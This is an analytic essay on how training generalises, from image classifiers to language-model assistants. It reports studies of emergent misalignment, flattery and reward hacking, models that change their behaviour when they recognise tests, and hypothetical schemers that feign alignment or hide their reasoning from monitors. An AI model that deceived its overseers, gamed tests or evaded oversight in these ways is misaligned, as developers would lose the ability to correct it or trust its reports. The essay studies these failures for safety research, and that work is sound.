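Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 trained models, from neural networks to much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by looking up similar ones. They tested the models on held-out pictures and on pictures from a different source, such as satellite photographs from later years. Models usually did worse on the pictures from the different source, but their held-out scores predicted how much worse.

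The researchers plotted accuracy on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p). Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean, so an accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches out the range near 100%, where a rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of mistakes. On this scale the results lay close to a straight line:

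Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on held-out data)

The table shows how well the line fitted. R² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A similar set that researchers collected later | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
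| ImageNet photographs | A similar set that researchers collected later | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite photographs, 2002–2013 | Satellite photographs, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |

Training a model for longer, adding more pictures from the same source or using different settings changed its scores on the test set and the new data together, so it stayed on the same line relating the two. For shifts like these, the model with the best test score will usually also do best on the new data.

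Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers. The two classes have averages μ and −μ, and the inputs scatter around them with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights w is then right with probability Φ(w·μ/(σ‖w‖)), so its accuracy on the probit scale is w·μ/(σ‖w‖). Now suppose that in the new data the distance between the classes changes by a factor α and the scatter by a factor γ, and that the class averages also move by β in opposite directions along a random line Δ. The classifier's new accuracy on the probit scale is:

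(α/γ) × (old accuracy on the probit scale) + (β/(γσ)) × cos(w, Δ)

With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given set of weights, so the cosine is close to zero. All the classifiers therefore lie near one line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to about 92%, and one with 84.1% falls to about 76%.

This argument depends on the shift being unrelated to the weights. Miller and colleagues point out that the relation can be far from linear if someone who knows the models chooses the shift. A stress test is a milder case, because its designers choose inputs on which a suspected shortcut fails. In the earlier example with a large and a small feature, reversing the large feature would reduce the accuracy of the classifier with weights (1/3, 0) from 100% to 0% and leave the classifier with weights (0, 1) at 100%.

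### Where the line breaks

The line also fails for some shifts that nobody designed to expose a shortcut. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on held-out samples, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The fit also depended on the type of noise added to CIFAR-10 photographs. R² was 0.44 with plain random noise, but 0.93 with noise that had the same statistical structure as the photographs.

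Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the usual line on satellite photographs but a different one on pictures from wildlife cameras. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet may make a network better at handling unfamiliar camera angles, which would help with wildlife pictures but not with satellite photographs, since those are always taken from directly overhead.

The linear relation is least reliable for data with spurious correlations, the kind that most shortcut research uses. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relation stays curved on the probit scale for datasets with spurious correlations and becomes straight for datasets without them. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) also found that such plots are not always straight.

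Accuracy on new data can differ a lot between random seeds even when the line fits almost perfectly. Suppose this accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 on the probit scale across all the models. With an R² of 0.99, the models still scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is about three percentage points for a model with an accuracy of 76%. Copies that differ only in their seed have nearly the same held-out score, so the line predicts nearly the same accuracy for each of them, and most of the difference between them is scatter. The line can be used to predict that a network with a higher held-out score will probably do better on new pictures, but D'Amour and colleagues couldn't have used it to predict which of their fifty matching networks would do best on pixelated ones.

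### How far a bad habit spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found the same kind of line in the behaviour of language models. They fine-tuned five models from four families on answers that showed a bad habit in one subject. The habit was either giving unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or excessively flattering the user on legal or medical questions. They then used a separate language model to measure how often each fine-tuned model showed the habit in that subject and in others, such as cooking or home repairs.

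The researchers varied the amount of data, the length of training, the learning rate and several other settings. They put the two rates, instead of the two accuracies, on the probit scale. In each of 14 pairs of subjects, one line fitted all five models with an R² of at least 0.9. Models differed a lot in how strongly they picked up a habit, but much less in how far a habit of a given strength spread.

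A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. In this test, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, so a forecast for a new model can be fairly rough. OLMo-3, one of the five, was a clear exception in some pairs. When the models were trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports, the slope for medical questions was 0.16 for OLMo-3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

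Developers often restrain fine-tuning by penalizing large weights or by training only a small set of added weights. In the largest model, neither method changed the slope by more than 0.13. Both methods reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn it less well.

Restricting training to a few layers had a larger effect. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time, and unsafe advice spread less when those layers were near the output. The slope between medical advice and home repairs was 0.63 for the earliest layers and 0.37 for the latest. If a model gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 16% of home-repair questions, further training that raised the medical figure to 84% would raise the home-repair figure to 36% with a slope of 0.63, and to 26% with a slope of 0.37.

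For unsafe advice, training the latest layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. But a model that flattered users on legal questions did so about equally often on other subjects, whichever layers the researchers trained. They don't know why depth matters for unsafe advice and not for flattery.

These lines predict how far a trait spreads once the training examples have demonstrated it, but not which of two motives a model will learn when both fit the training data equally well. If developers train an assistant to praise flawed business plans, a line could help them estimate how often it will praise bad poems. But if every plan in training is sound, an honest model and a flattering one would praise the plans at the same rate, so the line can't predict which model will praise bad poems.

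Training on one value can also affect other values, and this is harder to predict. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on 49 values from Claude's constitution, one value at a time. They measured how training on each value changed the model's choices when two values conflicted. The similarity of two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (rank correlation 0.05). The similarity of the model's internal activity when it acted on each value was a more useful predictor, though still far from precise (0.45). These results suggest that a developer who only reads a list of values could easily misjudge which ones will reinforce each other.

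### Emergent misalignment

A model trained to give one kind of bad answer sometimes starts behaving badly in ways that seem unrelated. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. When asked about other things, the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports misaligned answers at rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

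Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code alone can't explain the misalignment, and the reason for writing it seems to matter.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results with bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect the training drew on something already present in the model.

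To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, each active only occasionally. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after the harmful fine-tuning and tested those that had become more active. Ten strongly affected misalignment. The strongest was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

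In a model trained on insecure code, about 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to remove the misalignment that Wang and colleagues measured. They also found that learning to cheat on real coding tasks did not make a model broadly misaligned, although it did make the model more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open-weight models. In one of these models, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more often than any of their harmful fine-tuning did. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The influential features responded to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that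 a language model had written from the same material did. The form of the training text therefore matters as well as its subject.

Nadaf studied an ordinary 14-billion-weight model before any harmful training, comparing its internal activity on identical text when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described the speaker as cautious. The difference lay along similar directions in four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But blocking the shared directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the method doesn't separate that behaviour from the misalignment.

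### Choosing among characters

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues offers an explanation for these results. After pretraining, some characters are more likely than others for the Assistant, and each example in post-training counts as evidence about which one it is. For two characters A and B, this amounts to:

new odds of A over B = old odds × P(reply | prompt, A) / P(reply | prompt, B)

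Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer rather than a malicious one. The malicious programmer would put a security flaw in half of all programs, and the conscientious one in 5%. Each flawed program makes the malicious character ten times more likely relative to the other. After three examples the two are equally likely, and after six the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the malicious one. If the user has asked for flawed code to use in a course, both characters would supply it, so the odds barely change.

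The same reasoning explains some stranger results. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then sometimes answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by saying there were 38 US states. Someone who uses those names is more likely to come from that period.

On ambiguous data, both characters would give the same reply, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The persona selection model therefore predicts that when two motives fit the data equally well, the trained model acquires whichever was more likely for an assistant beforehand. This fits the Charter and Coin experiments, where earlier documents determined which motive the model acquired when every voyage was ambiguous. To forecast the result for a real assistant, developers would need to know the odds before post-training begins.

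The arithmetic is an idealization, since training adjusts weights and doesn't calculate odds. Training also doesn't have to produce one consistent character. Marks and colleagues expect a range of possible Assistants to remain, and the conversation can make some of them more likely. For instance, a prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can get a model to comply with one it would normally refuse. The character a developer observes in testing may therefore differ from the one that appears in use.

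They also leave open whether the Assistant's character explains everything the model does. At one extreme, the language model only runs a simulation in which the Assistant is the only thing with goals. At the other, the language model has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. The experiment could not show whether o3's growing tendency to side with its grader was a trait of the Assistant character or something separate from it.

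Nadaf's results are harder to fit into the simplest account, because insecure code did not cause more misalignment than the same code with an educational purpose. Misalignment rates were 1.8% to 5.2% with the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational version, although the first training step had moved the model slightly further towards misalignment with the insecure code. The effect of stated intent may depend on the model, or may be too weak to detect in a model of this size.

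Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality in the roles of 100 different people. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme answers 19% of the time. After training on insecure code it did so 73% of the time, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Its answers in a given role also became less consistent. A general knowledge test showed no clear loss of ability. If training had only swapped one character for another, there would be little reason to expect the model to play its other characters more crudely, so selecting a different character is probably only part of what training does.

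### When good behaviour spreads

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations used in training. In a reinforcement learning experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI, 5% of the training data consisted of conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. The model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, and significantly worse on three. The average improvement across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points.

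Those conversations covered twelve areas of life, so some may have resembled the tests. To check, the researchers trained another model with the 5% taken only from conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one test of whether a model avoids cheating at impossible coding tasks, it scored 0.40 out of 1, while the ordinary model scored 0.14.

When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the traits themselves, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests. When they kept the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions, it didn't improve significantly on any of them. This suggests that an assistant may not become good as a by-product of learning to be helpful. But the experiment doesn't show that the improved model aims at goodness, because a model that had only learned that graders reward honesty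 and caution would also do better on many of these tests.

The traits also seemed to last. After further training on bad medical advice, the model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without the reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at all at this stage, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

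Across a range of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between different alignment tests was only 0.107. This is more than chance would produce, but the tests did not all measure one underlying quality, and a model that does well on one may still do badly on another.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that the kind of training mattered a good deal for Anthropic's older Claude models. A model trained to advise people about ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas of its own. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results in separate audits.

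Liu and colleagues cite evidence that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice. The OpenAI result may therefore not hold for every trait and training method.

Good behaviour could spread predictably even where it spreads poorly. If a trait mostly stays in the context where the model learned it, the line on the probit scale would be shallow, as it was for unsafe advice when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the late layers. To test whether good traits follow this pattern, developers would have to measure a trait both in the contexts they trained and in others, over many training runs.

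## How far the precedents carry over

An assistant differs from an image classifier in who judges its answers, what it already knows when the relevant training starts, and how freely it can respond. These differences make the earlier experiments look too reassuring as precedents in some ways and too pessimistic in others.

### Raters who keep making the same mistake

Most of the random-seed experiments concern ties, where two rules fit the training data equally well. Human raters can break the tie. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of replies and prefers the worse reply in 5. The table shows how many of the rater's next 100 choices each rule would correctly predict for each kind of mistake.

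| The rater's five mistakes | Goodness | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 95 | 95 |
| The same kind of mistake every time | 95 | 100 |
| None, after an expert corrects them | 100 | 100 |

Knowing the rater's taste doesn't help predict a random slip, such as a click on the wrong button. But if the rater is always misled by a confident tone in answers about accounting, a reward model that tracks the rater's approval predicts every choice, while one that tracks goodness gets five wrong. This is a structural failure, and a developer who chose between the two by held-out score would wrongly pick the one that tracks approval.

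A network might still settle for a rule that is right 95% of the time, as image networks have done when they used a simple feature with that accuracy and ignored complex ones that were always right. But the amount of data matters. By Kasetty and colleagues' measure of message length, a rule that is wrong 5% of the time adds about 0.29 bits per comparison. Over 100 comparisons, that comes to 29 bits, too few to describe much about a rater. Over 100,000, it comes to about 29,000 bits, which could easily be enough for a description of what raters fall for.

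Reinforcement learning can also magnify a small error. Suppose 2.6% of an assistant's replies contain a flaw that raters like, and raters always prefer a reply with the flaw to one without it. In a random pair, exactly one reply has the flaw about 5% of the time, which gives the five misjudged comparisons. If the developer instead draws 32 replies and rewards only the highest-scoring one, a flawed reply is rewarded 57% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the 32 has the flaw. Real raters are less predictable and real training is less extreme, but selection would still make the flaw more common among rewarded replies.

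For raters like these, the seed experiments understate the pressure towards approval. The ink marks on skin lesions and the coloured digits are closer precedents, because there too the unintended feature predicted the labels better than the intended one. Correcting the five judgments would remove that pressure, but approval would still predict the ratings as well as the intended value does, as the last row shows.

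### What pretraining supplies

The network that sorted stars from moons started with random weights, whereas an assistant enters post-training having already learned from an enormous amount of text about honesty, flattery and good advice. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) treats a network's starting weights as a source of inductive bias alongside its architecture, and describes these biases as poorly understood. In post-training, the starting weights come from pretraining, so toy networks trained from random weights are a doubtful guide to which values an assistant will acquire.

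Some researchers find this encouraging. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made the case for continued worry in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). A more optimistic commenter replied that training a model on a written constitution works so well because pretraining has already given the model a large and well-specified concept of goodness.

But a model can have a concept without using it. The 100 copies of BERT had all learned a lot of English in pretraining, but their scores on sentences with subject and object swapped still ranged from 0% to 66%. Networks that could recognize birds still classified them by the background. Pretraining also teaches a model concepts that compete with goodness, since the same documents are full of flatterers and employees who work to please the boss.

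Hubinger describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on invented documents about a "reward model sycophant", an AI that does whatever reward models score highly. They then rewarded only some of the behaviours that the documents listed, and the model took up the others as well. Hubinger hopes that developers can use the same effect for good traits. They would describe all the traits they want, train the ones that people can easily check, and rely on the model to pick up the harder ones. The Charter experiments partly support this plan. Their documents helped models apply rules that no training example had used, though the largest model did so only about half the time.

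Hubinger also expects more capable models to take on different characters. A weak model is bad at acting as it imagines a superintelligent AI would, so training favours characters from fiction about AI. A stronger model can do this well, so training might favour superintelligent characters instead, including misaligned ones that hide their misalignment. The optimist replied that pretraining text contains almost no examples of superintelligent behaviour, so such characters would mostly be incoherent and produce clever-sounding talk. Neither Hubinger nor the optimist had experimental evidence for these predictions.

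Pretraining probably has a large effect on how likely a model is to learn each target, as the persona selection model assumes. The classifier results still carry over in one respect, because they show that pretraining on relevant material doesn't by itself make fine-tuned models generalize in the same way.

### One label or a mixture

A classifier shown a picture of a cow on a beach has to choose one label, but an assistant given the soup company's plan can praise the packaging, mention the cash problem in the fourth paragraph of its reply, and be blunter with a user who claims to be an accountant. Training may therefore never have to settle on a single target.

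*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) questions whether a trained model has a goal to find. It defends goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is only a way to summarize patterns of behaviour. On this view, a model learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may or may not find it useful to describe the result as a goal.

Belrose and Pope illustrate the view with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at small black dots, which are nearly always flies. Aiming at flies and aiming at dots would feed the frog equally well, so natural selection apparently can't favor one over the other. They answer that the frog has no precise inner aim to select, and that evolution only had to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

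This fits with defining targets by behaviour, but the original question remains. If someone scatters black pellets around the pond, the frog will either eat them or leave them, and the difference matters to the frog. For an assistant, the equivalent of the pellets is a plan whose flaws the rater can't detect.

Classifiers also use a wider mix of features than their outputs suggest. The best coloured-digit network still used colour as well as shape. Similarly, the Charter model came to weigh its rules against price, although Brown and Young's agents had fairly consistent preferences.

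Joe Carlsmith, who writes about risks from advanced AI, argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that a strange mixture of motives might be good enough. He is responding to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that training gives AI systems a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to earn reward, and that these drives will lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith agrees that this would be dangerous in a system that pursued long-term outcomes as hard as it could. But he argues that developers can aim for a more modest system that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to go rogue. Its motives then only have to together produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually receives.

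Carlsmith uses image models to argue that alien motives can be safe. These models make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would fool no human, so they evidently don't see as people do, yet they can be reliable enough for practical use, even outside their training distribution. Many classifiers are, but the pneumonia detector was unreliable on scans from new hospitals, which it needed to handle. The comparison therefore supports Carlsmith's claim but doesn't show how often alien motives will be safe.

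Carlsmith also admits that a system respecting a prohibition may find the nearest harmful plan that the prohibition doesn't cover, and that people find it harder to predict how inhuman motives will apply in a new case. Relying on such motives in systems smarter than people seems "extremely dangerous" to Carlsmith too.

Hubinger's greatest concern is that further training will turn a mixture into something more unified. Running a business for years rewards gathering resources and influence, and doing it well requires pursuing goals coherently over a long time. Hubinger argues that most systems that can do this would pretend to share their developers' goals in order to keep their own. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20–25%. In November 2025 Hubinger still considered this route the most worrying, although developers had done little training of the kind it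 requires. Optimists replied that most *mathematically possible* agents might behave this way, but training doesn't draw from that set.

In assistants trained mostly on shorter tasks, no single value will probably prevail over all the others. The classifier experiments are more useful here as evidence of how much influence each cue has and in which situations, which is also what the better texture and shape experiments measure.

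### Whether approval is easier to learn

One could argue that training will probably produce a target other than goodness, because many targets fit the training data and only one of them is goodness. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, describes the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. Belrose and Pope criticize a version of this argument from an earlier report by Carlsmith about schemers, which are models that behave well in training to serve some hidden aim. In that version, there are "more" schemers because almost any aim could lead a model to scheme, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific one.

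They reply with a parody that applies the counting argument to a network learning to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. Fixing 992 of the answers barely reduces the number of digits. Nearly all the remaining assignments get nearly all new sums wrong, so by the counting argument the network should learn only its examples, but in practice networks generalize to new sums.

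Belrose and Pope also point out that networks can be trained into bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded a network for failing on other data, which produced networks that fitted their training examples almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a nearby solution that scored 98.5%. Training must therefore favour some solutions very strongly, and we can learn little about which ones it favours by counting the alternatives.

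Defenders of counting replied under the essay that the parody counts the wrong things. A simple rule corresponds to many more settings of a network's weights than a complicated one does, so by a count of settings, networks should generalize. Another commenter objected that this prediction comes from how the rules are weighted, not from how many there are, which seems right. The same commenter brought up CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few percent of the levels was enough to make agents pursue the coin. Astronomically many bizarre rules would also have fitted those levels, and the agents learned none of them.

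The parody also has a gap, because it concerns only new sums of the same kind as the training sums, which ordinary held-out tests already cover. Shortcuts cause trouble after a distribution shift. The agents had learned a simple but wrong rule, running to the right, before the designers moved the coin. The debate therefore suggests that the dangerous alternatives to good values are a few simple rules, and that the vast number of strange ones hardly matters.

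Seeking raters' approval could be one of those simple rules. Raters often favor surface features of a reply, such as length or a confident tone, and these are easier to detect than whether a company will run out of cash. But raters mostly like good answers. To predict their choices closely, a model has to learn both what makes an answer good and where raters go wrong, while a model that aims for good answers only has to learn the first.

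The classifier experiments can't settle whether a trained model will learn to seek approval. They show that networks tend to learn features that are easy to extract, but researchers often picked or built the cases so that the shortcut was the easy feature. Belrose and Pope's case against schemers, which led them to put the chance of scheming at around 0.1% or less, doesn't settle it either. One of their reasons is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue. That reason doesn't apply to approval-seeking, which requires no such sudden change.

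The claim that approval is an easier target than correctness is still a guess. A researcher could test it more directly by adapting Hermann and Lampinen's method of reading features from a network before training. Before post-training, the researcher would measure how easily a language model's internal activity can be used to predict which of two replies is correct and which one a rater would prefer.

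### Tests that a model can recognize

Tests that put motives in conflict share a problem with the texture experiments, where the cue a network followed when cues conflicted wasn't always the one it relied on in ordinary photographs. A researcher who writes a flawed business plan for a test may make the flaw unusually obvious, and an assistant that warns about it may still praise most of the flawed plans that real users send.

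An assistant may recognize that it is being tested, a difficulty with no counterpart in image classification. If a model that aims at approval recognizes a test of honesty, it will answer honestly because the tester will score honesty highly. A model that aims at goodness will give the same answer, so the test cannot distinguish the two aims, even though the researcher designed it to put them in conflict.

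*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

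Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets an obstacle, such as a warning or restriction. All six of their models handled these obstacles worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose raised its success rate, and telling it a false purpose lowered the rate.

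The two results may agree more than they seem to, because the line that peralice added also tells the model what the benchmark measures. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a 2026 conference paper, supports this reading. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its written reasoning treated them as tests of its ability than when it treated them as tests of its limits.

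Researchers can look for such reasoning in what a model writes. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that signs of test awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, some of which reasoned about what the grader wanted. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that a model may adjust to a test without mentioning it, which people who read only its output would miss. Hubinger similarly argues that the misaligned characters researchers had found by late 2025 were easy to study because they stated their reasoning openly, and that more capable models may hide it better.

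One way around the problem is to avoid writing tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations, keeps all the earlier messages, and has an unreleased model write only the next reply. The model receives an ordinary request, so it has little to recognize as a test. OpenAI cautions that older public conversations may miss failures that occur in current private use. The method also covers only situations that have already come up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests hadn't caught.

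Even with real conversations, measuring how often the model praises flawed plans requires someone to recognize which plans are flawed. Stress tests therefore carry over less well from classifiers. A bad result is still informative, at least about the situation tested. A good result is weaker evidence than it was for an image network, and how much weaker depends on what the model inferred the test was measuring.

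### One run instead of fifty

D'Amour and colleagues could compare fifty copies of an image classifier, and Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models. The developer of a large assistant usually pays for only one full pretraining run, so it can't see how the results would vary between runs. Even three runs could miss the variation. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of producing a model that aims at approval and an 80% chance of producing one that aims at goodness. All three models would then have the same aim 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). Comparing successive products from the same company doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because they also differ in size, data and method.

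*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) treats this as part of a wider question: whether training is path-dependent, meaning that small changes to the process can change how the finished model behaves, especially on unfamiliar inputs. Path dependence could arise because features that a network learns early remove the pressure to learn others, as in gradient starvation. Training would not be path-dependent if later stages regularly erased what earlier stages had built.

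If training is highly path-dependent, developers can check a model's properties halfway through and expect them to last, and a small early correction may have a large effect. But two companies that follow nearly the same recipe could then get quite different models. If path dependence is low, one company's results are a good guide to another's, but early checks and corrections are much less useful. Hebbar and Hubinger didn't commit to either possibility and asked for experiments.

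One commenter was willing to bet that most current networks had basically no path dependence, since researchers replicate one another's results so often. Another gave a counterexample from a small network trained on a toy task. Penalising large weights for roughly the first 100 steps gave the network a different boundary from ordinary training, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed. Runs that differ only in their seed could therefore all agree, even though a slight change to the training recipe would have led them all to a different result. A third commenter suggested that path dependence might be low for a model's loss but moderate to high for particular behaviours, which matches what McCoy and colleagues had found with BERT.

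Another commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning may strengthen the effect, because the model's own behaviour determines what it trains on next. A model that happens to flatter early in training is rewarded for it, flatters more often, and so produces fewer frank answers, which would also have earned reward.

Users receive only one of the models that training could have produced, so a developer could reasonably ignore the others if tests of that model were reliable. Outside testers have often had even less to go on than developers, since they commonly received only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught several recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

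The seed experiments give a reason to suspect that assistants trained the same way may differ in hidden ways, but training is too expensive for anyone to measure this properly. A company's report that its assistant turned out honest is evidence about one training run, and a competitor who copies the recipe may not get the same result.

### Someone who can label the right answer

All the successful repairs to classifiers relied on a person who could tell the intended feature from the shortcut. Last-layer retraining needed a small set of correctly labeled pictures, and Lee and colleagues usually managed with 16. Anyone can label a cow in a desert, but the rater who receives the soup company's plan can't label it correctly. An accountant can, so for many of today's conflicts the repair carries over but requires hiring better raters for a small number of well-chosen cases.

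Hubinger doubts this will remain possible. As long as people can read a record of what a model did and judge it, they have what Hubinger calls ground truth, and can find a fault, fix it and check again. They lose this once a model's work is too complex for them to follow. In November 2025 Hubinger thought developers had not really reached that point. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly describes current work as alignment "on easy mode".

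*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could actually succeed in going rogue. Even expert developers can't test a system in such a situation, because a bad result would be the catastrophe they are trying to prevent. Carlsmith proposes that they first make sure the system follows instructions where mistakes are harmless, and isn't just pretending to. They would then study how its behaviour generalizes between harmless situations until they can justifiably predict what it will do in the dangerous ones. This resembles training a classifier for a hospital that will never release scans in advance. The tumour experiments are a discouraging precedent, since accuracy at one group of new hospitals didn't show which model would do best at another.

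The optimist who replied to Hubinger expects each generation of models to help supervise the next, so that a trusted model only ever has to oversee one slightly more capable than itself. As evidence, the optimist cites an experiment in which people with little expertise, assisted by AI systems, successfully supervised a stronger misaligned model.

Hubinger called this the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance, with two reservations. If ability grows exponentially, the gap between generations grows too, so each handover is harder than the last. And a misaligned model that helps design its successor might align the successor to itself, without needing the power to take over directly. One bad handover could then spoil later ones, whereas a bird classifier that fails has no influence on the next one.

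Hubinger also recommends more work with "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Because the researchers put the flaw in, they know what it is even when an ordinary rater couldn't find it, and they can check whether a proposed repair removes it. Developers would then have to use the repair on models with unknown flaws, and it would work only to the extent that the flaws researchers build resemble those that training produces by accident.
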